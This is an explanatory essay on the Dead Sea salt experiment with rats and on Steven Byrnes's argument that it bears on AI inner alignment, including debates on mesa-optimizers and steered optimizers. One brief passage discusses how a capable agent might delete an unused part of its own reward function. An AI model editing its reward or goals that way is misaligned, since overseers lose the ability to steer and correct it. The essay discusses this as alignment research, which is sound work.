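# Salt-starved rats and inner alignment: Steven Byrnes's argument from the Dead Sea salt experiment

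## The 2013 experiment: a hated cue becomes attractive

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, then psychologists at the University of Michigan, reported the Dead Sea salt experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained rats to expect a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, and the rats learned to keep away from that lever. They then used drugs to give the same rats a craving for salt, which none of them had ever experienced. When the lever appeared again, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, although water that salty had always disgusted them.

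Steven Byrnes discussed the result in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) because it bears on inner alignment, the problem of making a trained AI agent pursue the goal its designer set. He interprets the experiment as showing that the genome gave the rats a goal, eating salt when the body lacks it, before any of them had ever been short of salt. People who build AI might learn from how that happens.

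Robinson and Berridge were interested in addiction. Many addiction researchers held that a drug cue attracts only because of the rewards that have followed it in the past. A cue that had only been followed by bad experiences but became attractive overnight would be hard to reconcile with that view.

### What ordinary reward learning predicts

A cue is a signal, here a lever and a sound, that an animal has learned to connect with what follows it. The terms "reward function" and "value function" come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a program can learn from reward and punishment. A reward function is the rule that sets how good or bad an outcome is for a learner when it happens. The rat's reward function depends on its body, since very salty water is bad for a healthy rat but good for one short of sodium. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will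 follow from a situation. The rat relies on its value function when the lever has come out but no water has yet arrived.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method that corrects such estimates by the gap between predicted and received reward. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

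V(s) is the current estimate for situation s, r is the reward received there, and V(s′) is the estimate for the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error is added to the current estimate.

Suppose that a salty squirt is worth −1 to a healthy rat, that α is 0.1, and that lever and squirt count as a single step with no later reward. The lever's value starts at 0, falls to −0.1 after the first pairing and −0.19 after the second, and reaches −0.995 after 50. Now suppose the rat's body changes overnight so that the same squirt would be worth +1. This changes the reward function but leaves the lever's stored value at −0.995, because the rule updates V only when an outcome arrives, and none has arrived since the change. On the first test trial, the rat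 should therefore back away from the lever as it did the day before.

More trials without salt would make little difference. Ten presentations of the lever alone would raise its value to about −0.35, and no number of them could raise it above zero. Even if salt, now worth +1, followed every time, the lever would become attractive only after seven pairings at this learning rate.

Storing a separate value for each bodily state, which Dayan and Berridge's notation allows, would not save the rule. A rat that has never been short of sodium has no stored value for the lever in that state, and TD learning offers no way to derive one from the value stored for normal health.

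### Three levers and a night's wait

The behavioural test used 12 female rats. Because rats will not normally drink very strong brine, the experimenters implanted a thin tube in each rat to deliver liquid straight into its mouth. One lever, accompanied by a sound such as a tone, came before an infusion of 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound such as white noise, came before an infusion of sweet 17% sucrose solution. A third lever, with no infusion after it, served as a control.

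The infusions arrived regardless of what the rat did. Psychologists call this kind of learning Pavlovian, in contrast to instrumental learning, where the animal's own action produces the outcome. Because the salt lever didn't control the infusions and, as Dayan and Berridge note, its metal was not salty, gnawing it was of no practical use to a rat that craved salt. Byrnes at first described the gnawing as part of a foresighted plan, but added a correction in 2022 saying that the lever never did anything.

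After at least 50 pairings and a baseline test, the experimenters injected the rats one night with furosemide, a diuretic, and deoxycorticosterone, a steroid hormone. Together they imitate the signals that reach the brain when the body runs low on sodium. The test took place the next day, so the appetite had a night to develop. By "instant", Robinson and Berridge mean that the change was there the first time the rats saw the lever in their new condition. Byrnes mistakenly writes that the rats changed their behaviour "almost instantly upon injection".

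That first sight had to come before any new taste of salt, or the rats could have learned from the taste that salt was now pleasant. The levers therefore appeared without any infusion in the first half of the test. The choice of salt also matters, because laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food and almost never run short, whereas any rat has been hungry before and knows what food is like when hungry.

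### What the rats did

The first time the salt lever appeared after training, the rats approached it at once and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. All of them then stayed within 8 cm of it, whereas in training they had turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. One rat went to the slot before the lever had come out. The rats pressed the lever over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, but the percentage was bound to be large because rats seldom press a lever they avoid.

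The craving had little effect on how the rats responded to the other levers. They still approached the sucrose lever at about the same rate as before and still ignored the control lever.

The rats' expressions changed too. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something foul. Over 80% of the rats made some of the pleasure movements towards the end of the salt lever's presentations, with no salt in their mouths. When they received salt in the second half of the test, their pleasure reactions to it were 40 times the level of any previous day, and their disgust reactions fell by more than half. Robinson and Berridge detected no further rise in approach to the lever once the rats had tasted the salt as pleasant, though on the TD account that experience should have produced the entire increase.

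To check that the drugs had worked, the experimenters offered a weaker 3% salt solution overnight. The rats drank 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Robinson and Berridge call this a 775% increase, but 775% is the ratio of the two volumes, and the increase is about 674%.

Five days after the salt test, with the rats' sodium back to normal, the levers appeared alone again and the attraction faded. The article's text describes avoidance as returning only partly, while a figure caption puts the response at about its earlier level. Either way, a stored value for the lever makes the fading hard to explain. The rats' most recent tastes of the strong brine had been pleasant, so the lever's value should have risen and stayed high until the brine tasted nasty to them again, which had not happened. If avoidance returned only partly, some ordinary learning from the pleasant tastes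 may explain why it did not return fully.

Robinson and Berridge measured brain activity in 21 other rats using Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a bout of activity. Some of these rats saw the salt lever while craving salt, some craved salt without seeing the lever, some tasted salt while craving it, and some were in a normal state. The results were most striking in the rats that saw the lever while craving salt. Compared with the normal rats, their Fos was up by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in motivation. It was up by more than 600% in part of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, and by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Craving alone produced smaller increases in fewer places.

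These figures come from groups of about five rats, and the smaller rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, of over 333%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Fos also marks where neurons were active, not which of them made the lever attractive. The cortex may not have been needed at all. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which Wirsig and Grill removed the neocortex from rats and found that a new salt appetite still changed how the rats used what they had learned about salt.

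### Adding the body's state to a learned value

Robinson and Berridge described the reversal mathematically using a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). The model assumes that a cue has a motivational pull of its own, called incentive salience or "wanting". In the model, the brain recalculates this pull each time the cue appears, using what the animal has learned and the current state of its body. A positive number, kappa (κ), represents the effect of the bodily state. Kappa is 1 when the body is in the same state as during training. An appetite raises it and satiety lowers it.

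The simplest way to use such a factor is to multiply, and for a hungry animal and a food cue that works well enough. For the salt lever it gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues use a learned value of −1.3 for an aversive cue and let κ go as high as 5, and −1.3 × 5 is −6.5, a lever five times as repellent as before. Letting κ turn negative would fix the sign but upset the ranking: of several salt solutions, the one the animal had liked best would become the one it liked least. So for reversals they add the logarithm of κ instead:

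pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

With κ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and the lever's pull stays at −1.3. With κ = 5, the natural logarithm is 1.61 and the pull becomes +0.31, so the lever changes from repellent to mildly attractive with no new learning. The pull becomes positive only when κ is above about 3.7, so at κ = 2 the lever would still repel.

This reproduces what happened to the salt lever, but the other two levers are a problem if κ is one gain factor for the whole animal. It would then raise every cue's value by 1.61, as the third column below shows. The sucrose lever is at +1.3 in the sample values, and the control lever, which predicted nothing, can be set at 0.

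| Lever | Learned value | Pull if κ = 5 for all levers | Pull if κ = 5 for salt only | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −1.3 | +0.31 | +0.31 | Switched from avoidance to approach |
| Sucrose | +1.3 | +2.91 | +1.3 | Approached as before |
| Control | 0 | +1.61 | 0 | Ignored it as before |

A single gain factor, κ, cannot explain why the rats' response changed only for the salt lever. It would make the control lever more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats ignored the control lever. The sucrose lever is weaker evidence because the rats were already so keen on it that their response may have had little room to increase, whereas their response to the control lever had ample room.

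Zhang and colleagues' model has a separate gain factor κ for each appetite, which acts on the cues for that appetite's reward, as in the fourth column. The salt κ must therefore be matched to the salt lever, and they list this "specificity problem" among the challenges they leave open. A TD value can't provide the match because it doesn't record which outcome the lever predicts. Suppose another lever had always come before a mild electric shock and had also ended up at −1.3. Nobody would expect a craving for salt to make that lever attractive, even though its stored value is the same as the salt lever's.

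In their later analysis, Dayan and Berridge argue that for κ to work, the brain must know which reward the cue predicts, which a TD value doesn't specify. They conclude that the rats were using a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which draws on a model of what leads to what. The model could be little more than "this lever, then saltiness". They also acknowledge that κ describes the size of the change without explaining how the brain produces it, and that a full account still had to be worked out.

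However, the result may not require a model of what leads to what. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps TD learning but gives the learner a separate value function for each kind of reward, then adds them up with weights that depend on the body's current needs. Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of +1 because it predicts one unit of salt. If the weight on salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a depleted one, the lever's total value changes from −1 to +1 when the rat is depleted. The sucrose lever has a salt value of 0, so changing the weight on salt doesn't affect it. When Millidge and colleagues simulated the 2013 experiment, ordinary TD learning kept avoiding the salt lever, while their version reproduced the rats' switch to approaching it.

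This explanation requires assuming that the brain innately has a separate value for salt, which tracks how much salt is coming even when the animal has no use for it. That assumption seems reasonable for sodium, which animals have always needed, but much less reasonable for an arbitrary goal. The experiment does rule out a learner that keeps a single number per cue and changes it only through experience of the outcome.

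### Earlier salt cues and later tests

The reversal had precedents. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf reported that sodium-depleted rats pressed more on a lever they associated with salt. In 1978 Fudim gave rats flavoured solutions mixed with salt and later induced a need for sodium. The rats then drank more of the flavour that had been paired with salt, even when it contained none. Robinson and Berridge accept these findings as similar, but argue that they left open whether the cue had become attractive in itself or only signalled a way to relieve distress. The older studies also had not shown that a craving could overturn a strong learned disgust.

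A closer precedent came from Berridge's own laboratory, where Tindell and colleagues (2009) trained rats with one tone before brine three times as salty as seawater and another before sucrose, while recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum. During training, only the sucrose tone produced strong firing. After overnight sodium depletion, and before the rats had tasted salt again, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sucrose tone, while a control tone still produced little. The rats could not approach or gnaw a tone, so the firing was not a by-product of doing so. This evidence makes the 2013 result more credible than a sample of 12 would on its own, though it comes from the same group using much the same method.

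The experiment used only twelve rats. The effect was large and appeared in essentially every animal, so a fluke is unlikely, but this does not show how far the finding extends to other cues and procedures. Robinson and Berridge also worry that earlier training may have taught the rats to approach levers, making it easier for the salt lever to become attractive. The rats had spent days learning that another lever signalled sugar, and most had been through an earlier screening in which a lever signalled sugar pellets. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the control lever did not become more attractive, but a group trained on the salt lever alone would have been a useful comparison. In some other experiments, by contrast, rats did not change how they acted towards an outcome until they had tasted it in their new state.

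Later dopamine measurements do not fully fit this picture. Cone and colleagues trained animals to expect salt after a cue, either in normal sodium balance or while depleted, and then measured their dopamine responses in one of those two states. The group most like the 2013 rats was trained in normal balance and tested while depleted. According to van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, dopamine in that group responded to the salt itself and not to the cue, as it would in untrained animals. This conflicts with the κ model, in which a cue with a learned value of −1 should rise to about +0.1 on depletion when κ = 3. Van Swieten and Bogacz found no learned value that removed the mismatch.

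Cone's group measured dopamine, not approach, in about five animals per condition, so their finding is not a failed replication of the 2013 experiment. The 2013 rats had clearly learned something while in normal sodium balance, since they backed away from the lever. But Cone's finding does count against the suggestion that a burst of dopamine at the sight of the cue turned repulsion into attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) still described the evidence on dopamine's role in salt appetite as inconclusive. Its recordings showed that sodium deficiency changes how dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt, but they leave open how those neurons respond when a rat sees only the lever.

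## Byrnes's 2020 explanation: reward that depends on what the rat is thinking

Byrnes studies motivation in the brain to learn how people could control the motives of a future AI that works in a similar way. His 2020 post was a first attempt to explain the salt result. He has since marked it as deprecated and replaced it with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He began with the puzzle of how the rats could act on a value they had never experienced. Rats have always needed salt, so evolution could have given them an inborn desire for it when they run short. But their ancestors never encountered a metal lever that signaled a squirt of brine, so each rat had to learn about the lever in its own lifetime.

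Byrnes rules out ordinary learning from past rewards. He also rules out imitation, because no rat had ever seen another rat near a lever, and an inborn response to levers, because the link between this lever and salt was arbitrary. The rats' indifference to the control lever is further evidence against an inborn response.

Kevin Lacker, commenting on LessWrong, where the post appeared, didn't find the result remarkable because babies look for nipples before they have ever encountered one. Byrnes replied that newborns probably respond to hardwired smell and touch cues with hardwired movements. Evolution could prepare an animal to find nipples this way, but not to find levers that produce salt water.

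### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which in 2020 he called the neocortex subsystem, includes the neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain), the hippocampus, and parts of the thalamus and basal ganglia. In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), he compares it at the start of life to a machine-learning model with random weights, which can do nothing useful until it learns from experience. The subsystem gradually builds a model of the world and uses something like temporal-difference (TD) learning to attach reward predictions to the model's parts. Thoughts and actions with higher predicted reward then win out over those with lower predicted reward.

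The steering subsystem, which he then called the subcortex, issues the reward. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It has its own simple senses, with inborn detectors for things that mattered in evolution, such as faces, spiders and certain tastes, but it doesn't otherwise understand the world. *My computational framework for the brain* gives the example of a person who has lost a large bet and can't repay a loan shark. The situation calls for negative reward, but the steering subsystem has no concept of a bet or a debt. It can respond appropriately only if it receives a signal from the learning subsystem about what the person is thinking.

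Byrnes's central proposal in the salt post is an innate circuit that issues reward when the body is short of salt and the learning subsystem is expecting or imagining the taste of salt. He told a commenter, Gurkenglas, that he thought the circuit was innate because it would be simple, and because animals that had to learn by trial and error how to correct a salt shortage would often die first.

Byrnes thinks imagining salt can set off the circuit because the brain uses the same parts of its world model to predict, imagine and remember. *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), a post he wrote seven months earlier, suggests that the signals are simply weaker in imagination and memory. This would explain why people who remember dancing may move a little without getting up to dance.

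On this account, the rat's world model incorporates during training that a salty taste follows the lever. The circuit issues no reward at this stage because the rat has plenty of salt, and the brine itself brings negative reward. The drugs then make the rat salt-deprived, which meets one of the circuit's two conditions, but they don't change the world model. When the lever next slides out, the rat expects salt. A signal of that expectation reaches the steering subsystem, both conditions now hold, and the circuit issues reward. Thoughts of going to the lever become attractive, so the rat goes to it.

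The proposal also explains why the craving did not change how the rats behaved towards the other levers. The sucrose lever brings sweetness to mind and the control lever brings no taste to mind, so neither sets off the salt circuit. The proposal explains less well why a rat would gnaw a lever that does nothing, a problem Byrnes took up in 2022.

### How an innate circuit could recognise a thought of salt

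The circuit depends on a signal that the rat is thinking about salt, and the source of that signal is hard to explain. According to *Inner alignment in the brain*, an essentially random set of neurons represents each concept that an animal learns. Those neurons have no fixed location, so the genome can't specify a nerve fibre that runs from them to the brain's reward centre. Alex Turner later generalised the point in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compared the genome to an AI developer who wants to write, before training, a program that will read the finished network's estimate of how many trees there are. The developer can't, because nobody can tell in advance how the network will represent a tree.

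A commenter called Shmi thought the solution was simpler. The rat remembers that the squirt tasted salty, not just bad, so an urge for salt combined with that memory would explain everything. Byrnes basically agreed, but thought this left out the difficult step of linking the lever to the urge for salt. In the rat's world model the lever might be item 123456, one of a huge number of unlabelled items that get their meaning only from their connections to one another.

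The taste of salt is a good starting point because its signal travels from the taste buds to the brain along a route that the genome can specify. Byrnes considered three ways the brain could use this signal to develop one that indicates when the rat is thinking of salt.

His earliest idea was that the cortex already produces the signal the circuit needs. Many researchers, including the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, hold that the cortex constantly predicts its own inputs. If the taste signal enters the cortex, the cortex should also contain a prediction of that signal, and the genome would only have to specify one connection into the cortex and one out of it. The outgoing connection would carry a slightly early copy of the taste signal, and would also become active when the rat imagined salt. But Byrnes knew of no independent evidence for such a connection,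 and what he had read about the cortex's output layer made him doubt that this layer carries predictions of this type. He still considered the idea possible because he expects brains to do the same calculation in several ways if they can.

He then considered whether the brain could train the cortex to signal thoughts of salt. Suppose the cortex has a special output line, S, and the steering subsystem issues reward whenever S is active while the animal is tasting salt. The cortex would eventually learn to activate S during salty meals, and would then also activate it when the animal imagined salt. Learning this would take time, but Byrnes was more worried that S could stop carrying any information. When the rat is short of salt, the innate circuit issues reward whenever S is active, so the cortex could learn to activate S throughout every salt shortage, whatever the rat was thinking about.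 The 2013 rats had at most one night to learn this, but a wild rat that often ran short of salt would have many chances.

Byrnes had relied on a similar mechanism before. *My computational framework for the brain* proposed that the brain rewards the cortex for cringing before pain arrives, so a slight cringe reveals when an animal has pain in mind. He later added a note saying this was probably wrong.

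The explanation he preferred uses a separate learner, which the taste signal trains directly. *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (2020), published a few weeks before the salt post, explains how this differs from reward learning. Reward indicates only how well or badly a learner did, while a supervised signal indicates which output it should have produced. For example, a ball in the face shows that you should have flinched a moment earlier. Similarly, the taste of salt shows that the learner should already have been signalling "salt".

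This learner receives signals from a large, haphazard sample of neurons in the learning subsystem. In the simple version that *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* describes, it compares how often each neuron fires just before the training signal with how often that neuron fires in general. Suppose one neuron fires before 80% of salty tastes but during only 2% of moments overall. The ratio is 40, so the learner connects that neuron strongly to its output. Another neuron fires half the time whether or not salt is coming, so its ratio is 1 and the learner ignores it. The genome only has to supply the sample, the taste signal and the output line, because the learner works out which neurons are useful.

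The cortex can't corrupt this learner as easily as it could S, because taste, not reward, determines what the learner's output means. The cortex might still produce thoughts that trigger a wrong output for a while. Byrnes's example in *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* is a person who enjoys being frightened and watches the same horror film repeatedly. The amygdala, a region involved in fear, learns that the scenes don't lead to danger, so the film stops being scary and the person has to buy another one. By the same logic, a rat that often imagined salt without getting any would gradually lose the salt signal. In the 2013 training, though, salt reliably followed the lever, so the learner could learn to connect the two.

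Byrnes placed the salt learner mainly in the amygdala, but six months later he thought it was more likely in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum. He favoured this hypothesis because the mechanism would work quickly and reliably and roughly matched what he had read about the amygdala. The salt experiment doesn't support it over the other two hypotheses, since all three predict the same signal when the lever appears.

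An experiment on rats without a neocortex would better test the wider theory. Shmi doubted that the neocortex mattered. Byrnes replied that he had read parts of the older study of such rats that Dayan and Berridge cite, and that it had not tested whether the animals would seek salt from memory alone. He strongly expected that rats without a neocortex would fail the 2013 test, and was even more confident about rats that had also lost the hippocampus. If they passed, that would be strong evidence against his view of where the rat stores its knowledge of the lever.

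### Why the rats would not simply daydream

Byrnes wrote in the original post that the circuit rewards the thought of tasting salt. Two commenters objected. adamShimi pointed out that such a reward might reinforce whatever the rat decided to do after thinking about salt, even if it didn't lead to salt. ADifferentAnonymous compared the rat's task to choosing dinner. People can imagine a dish to judge how much they would enjoy it, but they don't usually want to fantasise about it until it arrives. If the thought itself brought reward, a salt-starved rat could get plenty of reward by sitting still and imagining salt.

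Byrnes accepted the objection and changed the rule to make the reward proportional to how fast the expectation of salt is rising or falling. The rat gets some reward when the idea first occurs to it and more as the idea becomes a definite plan, but gets negative reward if it drops the idea. The table compares the two rules, with the strength of the expectation on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What happens | Expectation of salt | Reward under the original rule | Reward under the revised rule |
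|---|---|---|---|
| The rat is not thinking about salt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The idea of salt occurs to it | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The idea becomes a definite plan | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| The rat goes on thinking about it | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| The rat drops the idea | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | +1.9 | 0 |

Under the original rule, every further moment of daydreaming would add another 0.8 of reward, but under the revised rule it adds nothing, and the rat loses all its gains when it gives up the idea. If the rat gets its salt instead, the expectation still falls to 0, which subtracts 0.8, but the salt itself brings a reward of, say, +1. The total is then +1, so the rat has a net gain only if it gets salt.

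Byrnes thought his revised rule might be related to a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning program extra rewards to guide it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra rewards leave the best way of behaving unchanged if they have this form:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

F is the extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is a number that the designer assigns to each situation. If Φ is the strength of the rat's expectation of salt and γ is 1, F is the change in that expectation. According to lecture slides on the theorem from Brown University (2024), without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero, or the learner could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop. In a talk on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes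 a failure of this kind, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles.

If the theorem holds for thoughts as well as situations, the reward for expecting salt can't give the rat its goal, because rewards of this form don't change which behaviour is best. The goal must then come from the reward for tasting salt when the body needs it. The reward for expecting salt lets that goal influence the rat's behaviour earlier. The 2013 rats needed this because they had not yet tasted salt while deprived of it.

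ADifferentAnonymous noticed that the revised rule also explains how a rat can learn from imagining something. A rat might expect the thought of salt to bring a reward of +0.2, followed by −0.2 when the thought ends. If the thought brings +0.8 today, the rat can expect −0.8 when it ends. The rat gains no reward overall, but it learns from the size of the first reward that salt is worth more than usual.

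This doesn't explain why an animal wouldn't hold on to a pleasant expectation for ever to avoid the loss. ADifferentAnonymous suggested that keeping up the thought takes effort. Byrnes had argued that experience also limits wishful thinking. When hungry people tell themselves that food has magically appeared in an empty cupboard, they also think "I am fooling myself", a thought that earlier disappointments have made unpleasant. He later came to think that the revised rule is right in other contexts but probably doesn't explain the rats' behaviour towards the lever.

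### The nativist alternative

The problem of recognising a thought of salt arises only if animals learn their concepts from scratch. Byrnes illustrated the opposite view by imagining what the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker might say, though he admitted that his version could be a straw man. On this view, the genome builds much of the machinery for understanding the world, including inborn modules for handling food and taste, planning routes, and representing objects in three dimensions. The food module would already have a place for saltiness, so the brain would not need to search the cortex for it.

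Byrnes replied that this may well describe what an adult brain does, but that learning could have produced all of these modules. He compared the distinction to that between a neural network's training algorithm and the workings of the trained network. He thinks the modules are learned for two reasons. He believes that all parts of the neocortex run roughly the same learning algorithm, and he can't see how inborn modules would take in learned content, such as the meaning of a lever, or exchange information with one another. The first reason depends on a disputed view of the cortex, and *My computational framework for the brain* concedes that the opposite of almost everything in it also appears in the neuroscience literature. The second is weak, as he acknowledged, since other people may be able to work out what he can't.

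A commenter, JenniferRM, proposed a more specific theory of this kind. She suggested that mammals have an inborn category for edible things, with a taste profile for each food. Inborn circuits would rank the available foods based on these profiles and the body's current shortages, and the brain would then look for a way to get the highest-ranked one. A salt shortage would move the brine from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

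Byrnes agreed that inborn circuits judge how useful a food would be, but he reversed the order. The learning subsystem first comes up with a plan, such as eating the carrot in the fridge, and the steering subsystem then rates it. He also objected that a theorist can't just assume the world model contains a type of item called "food", but must explain how a learned pattern, such as a carrot or a lever, becomes connected with the tastes that the inborn circuits recognise.

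## What the rats show about AI: the debate over reinforcement learning and inner alignment

In his 2020 post, Byrnes wrote that he didn't think any standard machine-learning algorithm could do what the rats did. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that some existing algorithms probably could. The exchange led Byrnes to narrow his claim, and it helps show what a learner must already have to behave like the rats.

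### A planner that can look up rewards and one that must learn them

Gleave proposed a toy version of the experiment in which an agent, which may or may not be short of salt, can press a lever or do nothing. While it has plenty of salt, it explores and learns that pressing the lever brings salt water. When it later runs short, it works out that salt water is now good and that it should press the lever to get some. This is model-based reinforcement learning. Gleave agreed that a typical model-free algorithm, which has no model of what its actions lead to, could not do this directly.

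The lever didn't control the salt water in the real experiment, so the toy case can't explain why the rats gnawed the lever. It only addresses how an outcome that has always been bad could come to look good.

Byrnes replied that the planner would have no reason to conclude that salt water was now good. A program learning an Atari game can't read the code that calculates its score and has to guess how scoring works from the scores it has received. The table shows what happens when an agent learns about reward this way, with salt water worth −1 in normal health and +1 during a salt shortage.

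| Short of salt? | Salt water? | True reward | Experienced in training? | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | +1 | No | −1 |

The last column comes from a simple reward model:

predicted reward = a × W + b × D + c × W × D

W is 1 if there is salt water, D is 1 if the agent is short of salt, and each is otherwise 0. The weights a, b and c start at 0, and the agent adjusts them to reduce its errors. Training moves a to −1. But D is always 0 in training, so b and c have no effect on any prediction and the agent never adjusts them. The correct value of c is +2. With c still at 0, the agent predicts −1 for pressing the lever and 0 for doing nothing, even when it is short of salt, so it doesn't press it. A planner that can query the true reward function finds that pressing the lever would then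 yield +1, and presses it at the first opportunity.

Two observations count against the explanation that the rats noticed they had never been short of salt before and explored to find out what had changed. Byrnes pointed out that they did not seem uncertain. They were also indifferent to the control lever, although an agent exploring a new bodily state would have at least as much reason to try a lever with a neutral history as one with an unpleasant history.

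Gleave said that most model-based algorithms he had seen could evaluate the reward function in any situation. Byrnes replied that some can and others can't. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, has the rules built in and can check whether an imagined position is a win. Its successor, MuZero, must learn to predict rewards from those it has already received. Byrnes then revised the post to say that the rats' behaviour rules out any algorithm that learns about its reward function only from past rewards. That includes all model-free algorithms and some model-based ones, such as MuZero. Gleave agreed with the new wording.

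Byrnes still doubted that the brain works like AlphaZero. The brain's true reward function depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones, and on calculations by millions of neurons, and he thought the brain couldn't realistically run all this on imaginary situations. He also couldn't see how the learning subsystem would query the reward function, or how such queries would fit with the evidence that animals choose using reward predictions learned by something like TD learning.

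These reasons are weaker against a query about salt alone, which would need little more than the body's sodium level and an inborn rule about salty tastes. AlphaZero also shows that a program can combine learned value estimates with exact knowledge of the rules. Byrnes's own circuit is close to a limited query, except that it responds to a thought of salt by actually rewarding the thought. Gleave considered this quite unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, where reward depends on situations and actions.

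The *Reward Bases* model lies between AlphaZero and MuZero, because it learns what a lever predicts but doesn't have to learn how the body's needs change the value of salt. The experiment rules out a learner that must discover by experience how a salt shortage changes that value.

The same gap could matter for safety. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes points out that in most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a part of the reward function that has never produced a reward has no influence on what the agent wants. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore delete that part before it took effect. The agent in the toy case, for example, would see no loss in deleting the rule that makes salt rewarding during a shortage.

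### Evolution's goal and the genome's goal

Byrnes had written that the genome was "trying" to give the rat the goal of eating salt when it is deficient, and that this had worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI alignment, objected that this was false in a way people must remember if they want to survive advanced AI. Evolution selected rats for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. The rats ended up with no concept of genetic fitness, but with complicated machinery that, among other things, makes certain imagined states attractive to a rat that has never experienced them.

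Yudkowsky argued that salt-seeking looks like a simple goal to people only because they share much of the rat's machinery and can understand the rat by empathy. In his view, the result was bizarre compared with the simple standard that evolution applied. By analogy, developers who train an AI on a simple objective might get a system that pursues something else entirely.

Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky meant different kinds of inner alignment, which he had distinguished four months earlier in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). In one, a training process searches for an algorithm that scores well, testing and adjusting candidates perhaps millions of times. If the resulting algorithm plans ahead in pursuit of a goal, researchers call it a mesa-optimizer. No person wrote the algorithm, and its goal is unknown by default.

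In a steered optimizer, by contrast, programmers write the learning and planning algorithm themselves. Another part of the program steers the learner while it runs, for example by sending it rewards. Training might take only one very long run. The learner is easy to understand at first but becomes harder to understand as it builds a model of the world. Here, inner alignment means the learner's goals match the formula that produces its rewards.

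The brain fits both descriptions, because evolution searched over whole brains and, within each animal's lifetime, the steering subsystem guides the learning subsystem. Yudkowsky's analogy puts the AI programmer in the place of evolution, while Byrnes's puts the programmer in the place of the genome, which builds the reward circuits. Byrnes said he would agree with Yudkowsky if programmers were going to produce AI by a process like evolution. He also admitted that he should have said the genome installed the goal in the rat's learning subsystem, not in its brain.

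The history of evolution shows that selecting for an outcome can produce an agent that doesn't want it, while the salt experiment suggests that inborn reward circuits can make a learner want something in a situation it has never experienced. Byrnes's reply therefore answers the objection that he had mistaken the rats' goal for evolution's. By his definition, the rats show successful inner alignment because they pursued salt before they had ever found it rewarding.

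The reply is less convincing as a reason for optimism about AI. Salt has its own taste receptors, which give the genome a reliable signal to work with, but there is no such signal for genetic fitness. Another commenter, azsantosk, suggested that humans would probably have been better at passing on their genes if they had wanted fitness directly, at least alongside their other goals. The fact that they don't may mean that abstract goals are hard to install in a brain-like learner, even if they are simple to state. The same difficulty may apply to making human welfare an AI's goal, since welfare is more like fitness than saltiness.

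Evolution also shaped the genome's reward circuits by testing them on vast numbers of animals, an advantage that programmers will lack. Byrnes gives a similar reason in his 2026 FAQ for why AI won't become kind in the way that humans did. Large training runs are too expensive for developers to search through millions of reward functions, so they have to write the function themselves and can use trial and error only to set a few adjustable numbers.

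Reward circuits can also fail to control a learner. Byrnes's example is a person who foresees that an addictive drug would produce reward and refuses it for fear of becoming addicted. If an alien had designed the human brain so that people would take the drug, the refusal would be a failure of inner alignment from the alien's point of view. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that some people go further and in effect edit their own reward function by taking medicines such as naltrexone.

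Refusing the drug works because just thinking about it doesn't create the addiction. Byrnes suggested that an AI might be easier to steer if the steering could respond to what the AI imagined or planned, before it acted. His explanation of the salt experiment offered a way to do this.

### Rewarding an AI for having the right thing in mind

Byrnes suggested that an AI could have a module like the separate salt learner in his favoured explanation of the rats. The AI's designers would label some property of its inputs, and the module would learn which internal states go with that property. The module would then reward the AI as its plans came to involve the property, which should help make the property one of the AI's goals. As in his revised rule for the rats, the reward would depend on changes in how strongly the AI's internal states represented the property. Byrnes said he didn't know whether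 this was a good idea but thought it deserved more attention.

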